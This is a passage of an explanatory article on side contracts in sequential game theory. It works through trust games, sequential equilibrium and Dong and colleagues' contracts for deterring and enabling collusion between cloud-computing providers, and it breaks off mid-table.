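# Side contracts and collusion in sequential games

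## What is a side contract, and how is a sequential game solved with one in place?

A side contract is a binding agreement among some or all of a game's players, added to the game's rules, that moves money or restricts actions depending on what the players do. Two bidders who agree that one will hold back at an auction in return for a payment have made a side contract, if someone can enforce it. A buyer and a seller who leave money with a lawyer until the goods arrive have also made one. In a sequential game, players move in turn, as in chess or most commercial dealings. A side contract often changes what the last player will want to do, and players who move earlier can foresee this and may change their moves in response.

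Game theory is traditionally divided into a cooperative branch, in which players can sign binding agreements, and a non-cooperative branch, in which they either cannot communicate or cannot bind themselves (Bonanno 2015). Bonanno's example of the non-cooperative case is an industry whose firms may talk to one another but may not lawfully agree on prices. Side contracts fall between the two branches. The players still choose their moves one at a time, each for their own benefit, but beforehand they can sign a contract that changes the payoffs from those moves.

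### Trees, strategies and payoffs

A game tree is a diagram of every way a game can go. It starts at a single point, called the root. At each decision point, one player chooses a branch, and each path ends with a payoff for every player.

A small trust game has three possible endings, written as pairs of payoffs with player 1's first. Player 1 can stay out, which ends the game at (1, 1), or trust player 2. If trusted, player 2 can share, which leads to (2, 2), or keep everything, which leads to (0, 3).

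A strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that never arise. "Keep, if trusted" is a strategy for player 2 even if player 1 never trusts.

Payoffs stand for what the players want, which need not be money. Bonanno illustrates this with two partners dividing a business worth $100,000. Amy, the senior partner, can offer Beth half or 30 per cent, and if Beth refuses they go to court, which leaves Beth with $20,000 after legal fees. If Beth cares only about money, she accepts $30,000, so Amy offers no more. But if Beth would rather lose $10,000 than accept an unfair split, Amy does better to offer half, even though the game tree and the sums are the same. In the trust game, we assume that payoffs are money and that both players want as much of it as possible on average.

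### Backward induction, without a contract and with one

Backward induction solves a tree from its last decisions to its first. At a decision point whose branches all lead to known payoffs, the player who moves there chooses the branch that is best for them, so the decision point can be treated as an end of the game with that branch's payoffs. This step is repeated up the tree until the root has payoffs.

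If trusted, player 2 keeps, because keeping gives 3 and sharing gives 2. Trusting therefore leads to (0, 3), so player 1 stays out and gets 1 instead of 0. The solution is (1, 1), although both players would prefer (2, 2). Player 2 could promise to share, but would have no reason to honour the promise once player 1 has trusted.

Under a side contract, player 2 hands a deposit of 2 to a third party before play begins. If player 2 keeps, the deposit goes to player 1; otherwise player 2 gets it back. Only the payoffs after "keep" change, from (0, 3) to (2, 1). Player 2 now prefers to share, since sharing gives 2 and keeping gives 1. Player 1 foresees this and trusts. The outcome is (2, 2), and player 2 gets the deposit back, so no money passes between the players.

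| Ending | No contract | Deposit of 2 goes to player 1 | Deposit of 3 goes to player 1 | Deposit of 2 goes to charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Trust, then share | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Trust, then keep | (0, 3) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Solution | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The size of the deposit affects both players' incentives. Keeping brings player 2 one unit more than sharing, so any deposit above 1 deters it. But player 1 receives the deposit after a breach. With a deposit of 2, player 1 gets 2 whether player 2 performs or not. With a deposit of 3, player 1 gets 3 from a breach and only 2 from performance. Both players are therefore strictly better off when player 2 shares only if the deposit is between 1 and 2. With a deposit above 2, backward induction still gives (2, 2), because player 1 has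 no move after trusting. But if player 1 could obstruct player 2's performance, or convince the third party that player 2 kept when player 2 shared, such a deposit would give player 1 a reason to do so.

The last column of the table shows why game theorists look at each part of a tree separately. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. When the forfeited deposit goes to charity, "player 1 stays out, and player 2 would keep" is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 would get 0 by trusting, and player 2 loses nothing by planning to keep because player 2 never gets to move. But if player 1 did trust, player 2 would share, since sharing gives player 2 a payoff of 2 and keeping gives 1. Bonanno calls a plan like player 2's an incredible threat. A subgame is a part of the tree that could stand as a game by itself, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out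 such threats by requiring that no player gain by deviating in the whole game or in any subgame. In trees where every player sees all earlier moves, backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

Sending the deposit to charity has another weakness, which Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, gives as a reason for leaving such clauses out of the standard model. Once player 2 has kept, both players would gain by tearing up the contract and splitting the deposit. If they split it equally, keeping brings player 2 a total of 2, the same as sharing, so the contract no longer deters keeping. A deposit that goes to player 1 does not have this problem, because player 1 would lose by releasing player 2.

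### When a player cannot see earlier moves

In many games a player has to act without knowing what others have done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two businesses in effect move simultaneously even if one commits to a marketing campaign months before the other acts, as long as the second has to choose without knowing about the campaign. A game tree represents this lack of knowledge with information sets, which are groups of points in the tree that the player about to move cannot tell apart. A strategy must name the same action at every point in an information set.

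Suppose that in the trust game, player 1 trusts player 2 by sending a sealed crate, and can choose to send a sound one or a spoiled one. Player 2 must decide whether to share or keep before opening it. A sound crate gives the old payoffs, (2, 2) if player 2 shares and (0, 3) if player 2 keeps. A spoiled crate gives (1, 1) if player 2 shares and (0, 0) if player 2 keeps, because it takes two people to salvage anything from it. Staying out still gives (1, 1).

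Plain backward induction cannot solve player 2's decision. Keeping is better if the crate is sound, and sharing is better if it is spoiled, but player 2 must make the same choice in both cases. Comparing the two options therefore requires knowing how likely each kind of crate is. That depends on player 1's choice, which comes earlier in the tree and has not yet been solved. Subgame perfection does not help either. A subgame cannot split an information set, so the only subgame here is the whole game.

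*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) makes beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs. The beliefs assign a probability to every point in every information set. Each player must act optimally at each information set given those beliefs, and the beliefs must be consistent with the strategies.

If player 2 thinks the crate is sound with probability q, keeping pays 3q on average and sharing pays 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so keeping is better when q is above one half. Player 2 can't be expected to share, because player 1 would then send a sound crate to get 2, and player 2, knowing this, would keep. So player 1 stays out. In one sequential equilibrium, player 2 plans to keep and believes that any crate that did arrive would probably be sound.

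This belief concerns something that never happens in equilibrium, so players can't learn it from observed play. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the full formal definition, which derives the belief from rare mistakes. It assumes that every player takes every available action with at least some small probability, calculates beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability, and then lets the probability of mistakes shrink towards zero. Beliefs are consistent with the strategies if this procedure can produce them in the limit. For example, if player 1 sends sound crates by mistake twice as often as spoiled ones, player 2's belief that a crate is sound stays at two thirds however rare the mistakes become. Keeping then has an expected payoff of 2, and sharing has an expected payoff of 5/3.

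Bonanno finds the definition hard to check in practice and its consistency condition hard to interpret. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, corrected a claim in the 1982 paper by showing that beliefs can pass the consistency test even when no single conjecture about how the opponents play would justify them.

A side contract can remove much of this difficulty. With the deposit of 2 back in place, payable to player 1 if player 2 keeps, player 2 gets 2 from sharing a sound crate and 1 from keeping it. If the crate is spoiled, player 2 gets 1 from sharing and loses 2 by keeping. Sharing is best at both points in the information set, so it is best whatever player 2 believes, and backward induction can resume as if the information set were a single point. Player 1 gets 2 from sending a sound crate and 1 from either alternative, so player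 1 sends a sound crate and both players end up with 2. Dong and colleagues use this shortcut in a game between two cloud-computing providers, where a large enough deposit makes the honest answer pay the second provider most, whatever the first has done.

The requirement to act well at every information set still matters when such a shortcut exists. If the forfeited deposit again goes to charity, "player 1 stays out, and player 2 would keep" is once more a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame-perfect, because the tree has no smaller subgame. Sequential equilibrium excludes it because keeping is the worse action for player 2 at both points.

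### What a side contract needs

Watson models a contract as transfers b that depend on the outcome of the game. These are added to the game's original payoffs u, so the players play a game with payoffs u + b. For the model to fit a real agreement, the agreement needs a trigger that somebody can observe, an enforcer, and the consent of those it binds.

Watson distinguishes what all the players can see from what is verifiable, meaning visible to the enforcer. A contract must specify the same transfer for any two outcomes the enforcer cannot tell apart. This restriction can defeat the purpose of a contract, but it does no harm in the crate game, because the enforcer needs to know only whether player 2 kept the crate, not its condition.

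In Watson's example, a manager sees which of three projects a worker chooses, but the enforcer sees only a good or a bad signal, so the contract can only pay a bonus for a good signal. The easy project costs the worker 1, earns the manager 7 and produces a good signal a quarter of the time. The middle project costs 11, earns 19 and produces a good signal half the time. The demanding project costs 22, earns 28 and always produces a good signal. The middle project has the largest joint gain, 8, while the other two yield 6. The worker will choose it over the easy project only if the bonus is at least 40, because raising the chance of a bonus from a quarter to a half has to cover 10 in extra cost. But if the bonus is more than 22, the worker will prefer the demanding project. No bonus satisfies both conditions, so the players have to settle for a joint gain of 6.

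Errors by the enforcer have a similar effect. Suppose that in the original trust game the enforcer catches 90 per cent of breaches but also finds a breach in 20 per cent of the cases where player 2 shared. Keeping then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 70 percentage points, so the smallest deposit that deters it rises from 1 to about 1.43. Player 2 would also refuse to sign a contract with a deposit above 5, because the expected loss from wrongful findings would exceed the gain from the contract. If the enforcer finds a breach equally often whatever player 2 does, no deposit deters keeping.

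The enforcer may be a court, a private arbiter or a computer program that holds the money. A deposit makes enforcement easier, because the enforcer does not have to collect from somebody who may have spent the money or left the country, but it requires player 2 to have the cash at the start. Models normally leave out the enforcer's own motives. Watson defends this as convenient but concedes that in an organised society all enforcement is at some level self-enforcement, since judges and officials have incentives too.

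Whether players consent to a contract depends on what they would get without it. Here each player gets 1 in the original game and 2 with the contract, so both have reason to sign. Player 2 would even pay up to 1 in advance for player 1's signature, and how the two divide the gain depends on their bargaining power. Only those who sign need to consent, so the same reasoning applies when they gain by making an outsider worse off. An agreement in which players promise to act together against an outsider's interest is a collusion agreement.

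### Moving money and removing moves

A contract could also make "keep" impossible rather than expensive. Player 2 might hand control of the proceeds to an agent or a program with instructions to divide them equally. The "keep" branch then disappears from the tree, so player 2 can only share, and player 1 trusts. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models contracts this way, as cuts that remove some of a player's future moves. A cut has to remove the same action at every point in an information set, because a strategy has to choose the same action at all of them.

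If the penalty for an action exceeds the most that a player could ever gain by it, the player never takes it, and backward induction gives the same result as if the action did not exist. In the trust game, any penalty above 1 is enough. A penalty can also make a threat credible. In an entry game from Bonanno's textbook, a monopolist earns $5 million if a rival stays out. If the rival enters, the monopolist can share the market, which brings each firm $2 million, or fight a price war that leaves both with nothing. The monopolist would share, so the rival enters. A contract that removed the option of sharing, or made the monopolist forfeit more than $2 million for sharing, would keep the rival out if the rival knew of it.

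A contract that penalizes an action leaves it available, so a player can still take it by mistake. Whoever collects the penalty may hope for that mistake, as player 1 does with a deposit of 3. If the contract removes the action instead, the player can't breach, and there is no penalty to collect. Penalties are also limited to what the enforcer holds or can seize, so breach is worthwhile whenever it gains the player more than that sum.

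### Binding agreements and repeated play

Players can also sustain cooperation, or collusion, without a contract if they expect to meet again. Suppose the two play the original trust game repeatedly with no known end, and player 1 trusts until the first time player 2 keeps, after which player 1 stays out for good. Player 2 gains one unit now by keeping but loses one in every later round, getting 1 instead of 2. If a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, the future losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) now, so player 2 goes on sharing as long as δ is at least one half. Player 1's threat to stay out deters player 2 from keeping, as the deposit did. Economists call such an arrangement self-enforcing.

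Repeated play supports cooperation less reliably than a binding contract does. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, player 2 will keep in that round, so player 1 will stay out of it. The ninth round then can't affect the tenth, so player 2 would keep in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Bonanno makes the same argument about a chain store that fights its first challengers to frighten off later ones. If the last town is known, backward induction predicts that the store fights none of them. A deposit, by contrast, works even in a single round between strangers.

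In practice, outside enforcement and the parties' own incentives often occur together. Watson (2013), in *Contract and Game Theory*, models relationships that rely on each for different things, and the later article describes almost all contracts as such a mixture. The trust game shows why the mixture can help. A deposit of one half, renewed each round, is too small to deter player 2 in a single round, but in the repeated game it lowers the patience player 2 needs from a δ of one half to one third.

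The distinction has mattered for collusion because firms that fix prices in breach of antitrust law cannot ask a court to punish a partner who undercuts them. They have had to rely on repeated dealings or private enforcement. Dong and colleagues argue that colluders can also make promises enforceable without a court by locking up deposits in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold funds and pay them out by fixed rules.

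## How does an enforceable collusion agreement make joint cheating the equilibrium?

Dong and colleagues study a client that rents computing power for a task it cannot run itself, so it cannot tell whether the answer it receives is right. The client can pay two providers for the same computation and compare their answers, but if both skip the work and send the same wrong answer, they pass the comparison and both get paid. In the model, the client offers a contract that sets the providers against each other, and the providers then sign a side contract that undoes its effect.

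There are only two providers because of cost. Dong and colleagues report that a cryptographic proof of correctness typically costs a thousand to a billion times as much as the computation itself, and that most schemes that compare copies of the computation need at least three. In their sample calculations, renting saves a company 50 to 69 per cent of what its own machines would cost. Even with a 69 per cent saving on each copy, three copies cost 93 per cent of the in-house price, while two cost 62 per cent.

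### The client's contract

The "Prisoner's contract" binds the client and both providers. Each provider locks up a job deposit d before starting. The client promises each of them a fee w for the correct answer by a deadline, and an arbiter stands ready to redo the computation for a fee ch. What happens after the deadline depends on the answers:

- If the two answers match, the client pays both fees and returns both deposits.
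- If neither provider has answered, the client keeps both deposits.
- If the answers differ or one is missing, the client calls the arbiter. A provider whose answer is wrong or missing loses its deposit to the client, whatever the reason for the fault.
- If the arbiter finds only one provider at fault, the other gets its fee, its own deposit and a bonus of d − ch, which is what remains of the cheater's deposit after the arbiter's fee.

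Another clause protects the providers from a client who does nothing. After a final deadline, each provider who delivered an answer receives the fee and gets their deposit back.

In the running example, the fee w is 10, the computation costs each provider c = 6, the arbiter charges ch = 25, and the job deposit d is 40. The arbiter must charge more than the two providers' fees combined, or the client would hire the arbiter instead. Making up a plausible wrong answer costs a provider nothing.

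Four payoffs are possible. A provider who does the work and gets the ordinary fee earns w − c = 4. If both providers send the same wrong answer, each keeps the whole fee, w = 10. A provider at fault in a dispute loses its deposit and gets −d = −40. A lone honest provider earns the fee and the bonus minus the computing cost, w − c + d − ch = 19, which Dong and colleagues abbreviate to z. In the table, "anything else" means a different wrong answer or no answer.

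| | Provider 2: correct answer | Provider 2: agreed wrong answer | Provider 2: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1: correct answer | (4, 4) | (19, −40) | (19, −40) |
| Provider 1: agreed wrong answer | (−40, 19) | (10, 10) | (−40, −40) |
| Provider 1: anything else | (−40, 19) | (−40, −40) | (−40, −40) |

The providers answer without seeing each other's answers. In the game tree, provider 1 moves first, at the root, which is an information set by itself. Provider 2 then moves at one of three points, one for each action provider 1 may have taken, and all three are in a single information set. The client and the arbiter are not players, because the model fixes their behaviour in advance.

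### Why honesty is the only equilibrium

The proof starts with provider 2, who must choose one answer for all three points.

If provider 1 sent the correct answer, provider 2 gets w − c by sending it too and −d by sending anything else. No provider accepts a job that pays less than it costs, so w − c is at least zero and sending the correct answer is better. If provider 1 sent something other than the correct or the agreed answer, provider 2 gets z by sending the correct answer and −d by sending anything else.

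In the remaining case, provider 1 sent the agreed wrong answer, and provider 2 gets w by matching it or z by betraying. Since z equals w + (d − c − ch), betrayal pays more exactly when d exceeds c + ch. In the example, c + ch is 31 and the deposit d is 40, so provider 2 gains 9 by betraying.

When d exceeds c + ch, the correct answer is strictly best for provider 2 at every point in its information set, so provider 2 sends it regardless of its beliefs about provider 1. Provider 1 foresees this and knows it will get w − c for the correct answer and −d for anything else, so it also sends the correct answer. Because every comparison is strict, neither provider would randomize between answers, and this is the only equilibrium.

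In this equilibrium, provider 2 is certain that provider 1 answered correctly. This belief is consistent because, if provider 1 makes each of its two possible mistakes with probability 1/k, provider 2 should assign probability (k − 2)/k to a correct answer, which tends to 1 as k grows.

The contract takes its name from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Both providers would prefer (10, 10) to (4, 4), but talking alone does not achieve this. In Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (1/2)*, a plain account of the scheme, the reader has to choose a reply when one provider invites the other to cheat. Accepting and then sending the correct answer is never worse than declining, and it earns the most if the invitation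 was sincere. The inviter may be planning to do the same, so the invitation could be a trap.

A smaller job deposit would leave the client exposed even to an agreement that nobody enforces. With d = 30, z falls to 9, and a provider who expects the other to send the agreed wrong answer would rather match it and get 10. Joint cheating is then an equilibrium alongside joint honesty. But a provider who cheats loses 30 if the other is honest, so it would send the wrong answer only if it were more than 97 per cent sure that the other would too.

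### The providers' contract

With the larger deposit, neither provider can believe the other's promise to collude. The "Colluder's contract" of Dong and colleagues makes that promise credible. Either provider can be the ringleader, who proposes a particular wrong answer and pays a collusion deposit t and a bribe b into a smart contract. The follower also pays in t. Both must pay before the client's deadline, so that each knows the other has committed before it sends anything. In the example, t is 60 and b is 3.

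After the client's contract ends, the program divides the money according to what each provider sent. If both sent the agreed wrong answer, each gets its deposit back and the follower also gets the bribe. If only one sent it, that provider gets the full 2t + b. If neither sent it, both get back what they paid in. Dong and colleagues note that punishing both providers in this last case would not change the equilibrium.

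The enforcer only needs to see the two answers, which the client's contract already records. It doesn't need to know why a provider deviated or what the correct answer is.

The payoffs after signing combine both contracts:

| Ringleader sends | Follower sends | Ringleader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct answer | w − c = 4 | w − c = 4 |
| Correct answer | Agreed wrong answer | z − t − b = −44 | t + b − d = 23 |
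| Correct answer | Anything else | z = 19 | −d = −40 |
| Agreed wrong answer | Correct answer | t − d = 20 | z − t = −41 |
| Agreed wrong answer | Agreed wrong answer | w − b = 7 | w + b = 13 |
| Agreed wrong answer | Anything else | t − d = 20 | −d − t = −100 |
| Anything else | Correct answer | −d = −40 | z = 19 |
| Anything else | Agreed wrong answer | −d − t − b = −103 | t + b − d = 23 |
| Anything else | Anything else | −d = −40 | −d = −40 |

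The game now has four information sets. The ringleader decides whether to propose collusion, the follower decides whether to join, the ringleader chooses an answer, and the follower chooses an answer without seeing the ringleader's. If the ringleader makes no proposal or the follower refuses, only the client's contract applies and both get 4.

Backward induction begins with the follower's answer. If the ringleader sent the correct answer, the follower gets 23 from the agreed wrong answer and 4 from the correct one. If the ringleader sent the agreed wrong answer, the follower gets 13 from sending it too and −41 from sending the correct one. If the ringleader sent anything else, the follower gets 23 from the agreed wrong answer and 19 from the correct one. The agreed wrong answer is therefore the follower's best choice whatever it believes the ringleader sent. Its beliefs did not matter under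 the client's contract alone either, but there the best choice was the correct answer.

The ringleader, knowing this, gets 7 from the agreed wrong answer, −44 from the correct one and −103 from anything else, so it keeps to the agreement. The follower therefore expects 13 from joining and 4 from refusing, so it joins. The ringleader expects 7 from proposing and 4 from staying silent, so it proposes. Joint cheating is the only sequential equilibrium. The client pays 20 for a wrong answer, and the collusion deposits are returned in full.

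*Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) makes the same distinction for a decentralized storage network, treating coalitions that can commit in advance to a joint strategy as a stronger threat than coalitions whose members stay free to deviate. Even with commitment, a coalition of fewer than half the storage providers can gain at most what its members would have spent on auditing one another. The two cloud providers face no such limit, because their agreement includes everyone whose answer could contradict theirs.

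### The bribe

The ringleader earns w − b from collusion and w − c from honesty, so it proposes collusion only if the bribe b is less than c, the computing cost it saves.

The follower needs no bribe in this model, because it would get 10 from joining without one and 4 from refusing. Collusion saves the two providers a total of 12 in computing costs, and the bribe only shifts part of that saving from the ringleader to the follower. If the ringleader could choose b, it would choose zero by backward induction. A positive bribe makes more sense if joining has drawbacks that the model omits, such as legal risk. The bribe also makes following more attractive than leading, at 13 against 7, so each provider would rather wait for the other to propose. The model avoids this problem by assigning the roles at the start.

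### How large the collusion deposit must be

For the agreed wrong answer to be the follower's best choice at all three points, the deposit has to pass three tests:

- If the ringleader sent the correct answer, the follower compares t + b − d with w − c, so t must exceed w − c + d − b, or 41.
- If the ringleader sent the agreed wrong answer, the follower compares w + b with z − t, so t must exceed z − w − b, or 6.
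- If the ringleader sent anything else, the follower compares t + b − d with z, so t must exceed z + d − b, or 56.

The last test is the hardest to pass because a follower who sends the correct answer in that case does very well. Both providers have broken the agreement, so the follower gets its collusion deposit back, and as the only honest provider it also collects the client's bonus. For the follower to do better by keeping the agreement, the money the ringleader forfeits must exceed the 19 that the follower gives up plus the job deposit of 40 that it loses. This test gives the condition that Dong and colleagues state, t > z + d − b.

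The case never arises in equilibrium because, whatever the follower does, the ringleader gets more from the agreed wrong answer than from an answer that is neither agreed nor correct. It gets 20 instead of −40 if the follower breaks the agreement, and 7 instead of −103 if the follower keeps it. A follower whose beliefs are consistent with the ringleader's strategy therefore assigns the case zero probability.

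A deposit above 41 is therefore enough to make joint cheating the only sequential equilibrium. The stricter condition also ensures that the follower cheats even if it holds strange beliefs about the ringleader. With a deposit between 9 and 41, joint cheating is still an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which the providers sign the agreement and then both send the correct answer. Below 9, the ringleader would rather send the correct answer and forfeit its deposit than keep to the agreement.

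A client who suspects such a contract gains little by raising the job deposit, d. The colluders' payoffs, w − b and w + b, do not depend on d, because matching answers never put the job deposit at risk. A higher d only means that the colluders have to lock up more money. Under the stricter condition, each extra unit of job deposit requires two more units of collusion deposit, so with d = 100 each colluder would need a collusion deposit of more than 176.

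Locking up the deposits may still be a real obstacle. In the example, the ringleader locks up 103 in total and the follower 100, for a job with a fee of 10. The ringleader gains 3 by locking up an additional 63, so it would have no reason to collude if tying up that money for the length of the job cost it more than 3. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that even the honest contract requires large cash reserves from a provider with many clients.

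*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of deposits, one for honest service and one for loyal collusion, in a model of robots controlled by language models.

### Each colluder profits when the other breaks the agreement

Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* presents the collusion deposit as a promise to compensate for any damage a betrayal causes. In its example, the compensation exceeds the damage. If the follower betrays, the ringleader loses its job deposit and is left with −40 instead of the expected 7, a loss of 47, but receives 60 in compensation. If the ringleader betrays, the follower loses 53 and receives 63.

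Each colluder therefore does better when the other breaks the agreement than when both keep it: the ringleader gets 20 instead of 7, and the follower gets 23 instead of 13. The same problem arose in the trust game when the deposit was larger than what player 1 stood to gain from performance. Here the stricter condition on t guarantees the problem, at least for the ringleader, who profits from the follower's breach whenever t exceeds w + d − b. That sum is always smaller than z + d − b, because the client's contract works only if z exceeds w. The follower profits from the ringleader's breach if t exceeds w + d, which is 50 in this example.

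Within the model this does no harm, because neither provider has a move that could make the other fail, but real providers might have one. A missed deadline counts as a breach, so a ringleader who could cut the follower's connection for an hour would gain 13, while the follower's payoff would drop from 13 to −100. The follower could gain 10 by doing the same to the ringleader. A follower who thought the chance of such an attack was above about 8 per cent would do better to refuse the agreement and take the honest payoff of 4.

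The ringleader could provoke a breach by giving the follower a corrupted copy of the wrong answer, so that their answers failed to match. Dong and colleagues' protocol prevents this by having the ringleader store sealed versions of the answer in the smart contract and give the follower the means to check its copy against them before the follower pays anything in. This check does not protect against a missed deadline.

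A smaller deposit would remove the temptation to sabotage the agreement. With t = 45, joint cheating is still the only sequential equilibrium, but neither player gains from the other's breach. The ringleader gets 5 if the follower breaches and 7 if the follower complies, while the follower gets 8 if the ringleader breaches and 13 if the ringleader complies. Any deposit between 41 and 47 keeps joint cheating as the only sequential equilibrium and gives neither player a motive for sabotage. Colluders who trust each other's reasoning can therefore use a deposit in this range, but an agreement that holds whatever the follower believes requires a larger deposit, which brings the motive back.

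### What the result depends on

Dong and colleagues assume that both providers have the same computing cost, c, and that everybody knows it. They remark that cost is not a decisive factor, and the inequalities support this. No provider accepts a fee below its cost, so c is at most 10, and a job deposit above w + ch = 35 deters a lone cheater whatever its cost. Colluders can similarly allow for uncertainty about cost by setting the collusion deposit above 62, which meets the strict condition even for a follower who can compute for free.

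They also assume that providers are risk neutral, caring only about their average payoff, and suggest adjusting the deposits for providers with other attitudes to risk. The proofs make little use of this assumption. Each step compares sums of money that are certain once the other provider's answer is given, so anyone who prefers more money to less will rank them the same way.

Attitudes to risk start to matter when outcomes depend partly on chance, for instance because of accidents. The client's contract penalises accidental failures the same way as deliberate ones, and the providers' contract doubles the amount at stake. Suppose the ringleader's delivery sometimes fails at random and the follower's never does. An honest provider loses 46 in such an accident, including the wasted computation, while a ringleader loses 103. Even a risk-neutral ringleader would choose not to collude if the chance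 of failure exceeded 5 per cent, and a risk-averse one would be deterred by a smaller chance.

The arbiter must be reliable. If it blamed the wrong provider in more than about 14 per cent of disputes, betraying a fellow cheater would bring less than 10 on average, and the providers could sustain joint cheating without signing anything. The task must also have a single correct answer, or two honest providers might disagree. If a computation uses random numbers, the client can supply the seed that generates them.

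The model excludes money from outside. A rival of the client who offered one provider more than 44 for a wrong answer could break the honest equilibrium, and the client would have to raise the job deposit to match. Legal fines would help the client, because collusion saves the providers only 12 in total, and total expected fines above that would make it unprofitable at any bribe. The result also requires someone to enforce the providers' agreement faithfully, even though its purpose is to cheat a customer.

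The analysis so far covers a single job. Wang, Ren and Song argue in *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* that over many rounds the profits of collusion grow and the providers come to trust each other, so that deposits alone no longer deter them. The example partly supports this. Suppose the same two providers meet repeatedly under the client's contract, with no contract of their own, and cheat together until one betrays the other, after which both stay honest. A provider who betrays gains 9 once and loses 6 in every later round, so the two can keep cheating if each values a payoff in the next round at 60 per cent or more of the same payoff now. Raising the job deposit to 100 lifts that threshold to 92 per cent. A larger deposit therefore makes collusion harder to sustain through repeated dealings, but colluders with an enforceable contract can respond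 by locking up more money.

The model's most important assumption is that the client is honest and "lazy", meaning that it never calls the arbiter without clear evidence of a problem. A dishonest client could gain from disputes, because the client pays 20 when both providers perform but only 10 when one is at fault, and it comes out 55 ahead when both are. Dong and colleagues leave the case of a self-interested client to future work.

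Joint cheating is safe because the client doesn't call the arbiter when the two answers match. Calling it would cost the client 25, but if both answers are wrong, the client saves 20 in fees and keeps 80 in deposits. The call therefore pays for itself once the client puts the chance of joint cheating above one quarter, even if the client places no value on learning the correct answer. A client who understood the game and knew that its providers could sign a Colluder's contract would have good reason to put the chance that high.

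Random checks would also prevent collusion. If the client called the arbiter on 13 per cent of matching pairs, colluders would lose 13 on average in fees and deposits to save 12 in computing costs, and no bribe could make the agreement worthwhile for both. The checks would cost the client 3.25 per job on average. But if they worked, they would never catch anyone, so the client would be tempted to skip them and would need a way to commit to them. Dong and colleagues instead keep the lazy client and give it evidence through a "Traitor's contract", which rewards a colluder for reporting the agreement.

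## Can a reward for betrayal break an enforceable collusion agreement?

The client could try paying one of the providers to break the collusion agreement. In the running example, a follower who joins and then sends the correct answer forfeits the collusion deposit of 60 and ends with −41, while one who keeps to the agreement ends with 13. The client would therefore have to offer more than 54, on a job with a fee of 10. Colluders who knew of the offer could raise the collusion deposit by the same amount, which would only tie up more of their money, and the client would have to raise its offer again. Dong and colleagues see no end to this loop of contracts and counter-contracts. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) similarly proves that when a smart contract bribes the participants who run a blockchain, nobody who has taken the bribe ever gains by disobeying if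 the deposit is large enough.

### Paying for a report

The "Traitor's contract" of Dong and colleagues instead rewards a colluder who keeps to the agreement and reports it to the client. The follower submits the agreed wrong answer under the client's contract, so it keeps its collusion deposit, and privately gives the client the correct answer. The client calls the arbiter, who finds both official answers wrong. Both providers lose their job deposits, but the client repays the follower's loss and adds a reward.

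Without that compensation, nobody would report. A follower who reported and still sent the agreed wrong answer would lose its job deposit and end with −37, even with the bribe. A follower who reported and then sent the correct answer would lose its collusion deposit and end with −41.

The contract has these terms:

- The client signs only with a provider already bound by the client's contract, and only with the first one to report.
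- Before the deadline for answers, the client locks up w + 2d − ch, which is 65, and the reporter locks up the arbiter's fee, ch = 25.
- By the same deadline, the reporter gives the client a private answer, which may differ from its official one.
- The client must call the arbiter even if the official answers match.
- The arbiter's verdict on the official answers decides who gets the 90 in the contract, as the table below sets out.
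- If the final deadline passes without a settlement, a reporter who delivered a private answer gets whatever money is left.

| Who is at fault, according to the arbiter | Private answer | Reporter gets | Client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither provider | Any | 0 | 90 |
| Only the reporter | Correct | 35 | 55 |
| Both providers | Correct | 90 | 0 |
| Any other case | – | 25 | 65 |

After a true report, the reporter recovers its own 25 and receives the client's 65. Of the 65, 40 replaces the lost job deposit, and the other 25 equals the fee and bonus that a lone honest provider would have earned under the client's contract. The reporter also keeps the bribe of 3 and has spent 6 computing the correct answer, so it ends with 25 + 3 − 6 = 22, or z + b.

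The forfeited deposits pay for most of this. The client collects 80 from the two providers and pays the arbiter 25 and the reporter 65, for a net cost of 10, or one fee. If the arbiter finds nobody at fault, the client pays two fees and the arbiter but keeps the reporter's 25, for a net cost of 20. The net cost is also 20 if only the reporter is at fault and its private answer is correct. The client's net cost under any verdict is at most the two fees it agreed to pay at the start.

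### Solving the full game

The ringleader decides whether to propose collusion, and the follower decides whether to join. A follower who joins also chooses to stay silent, report with a correct private answer, or report with a wrong one. The ringleader then picks an official answer without knowing whether the follower has reported, and the follower picks one without seeing the ringleader's. The follower remembers its own reporting choice, so its last decision has three information sets, and the game has seven in total.

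Backward induction starts with the follower's official answer. The agreed wrong answer is the follower's best choice, whether or not it made a report and whatever the ringleader sent. If it made no report, only the client's contract and the collusion agreement apply. If it made a report with a correct private answer, the agreed wrong answer gives it 27 if the ringleader sent the correct answer, 22 if the ringleader kept to the agreement and 82 if the ringleader sent anything else. The best alternatives give −21, −41 and 19 in those three cases. If the private answer was wrong, the agreed wrong answer gives 23, −37 and 23, and the payoffs from the best alternatives are the same as before.

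The follower therefore sends the agreed wrong answer in all three information sets. The next table gives the payoffs that remain possible, with the ringleader's first. These payoffs follow from the formulas in the appendix to Dong and colleagues' paper.

| Ringleader sends | Follower stayed silent | Follower reported, correct private answer | Follower reported, wrong private answer |
|---|---|---|---|
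| Correct answer | (−44, 23) | (−44, 27) | (−44, 23) |
| Agreed wrong answer | (7, 13) | (−43, 22) | (−43, −37) |
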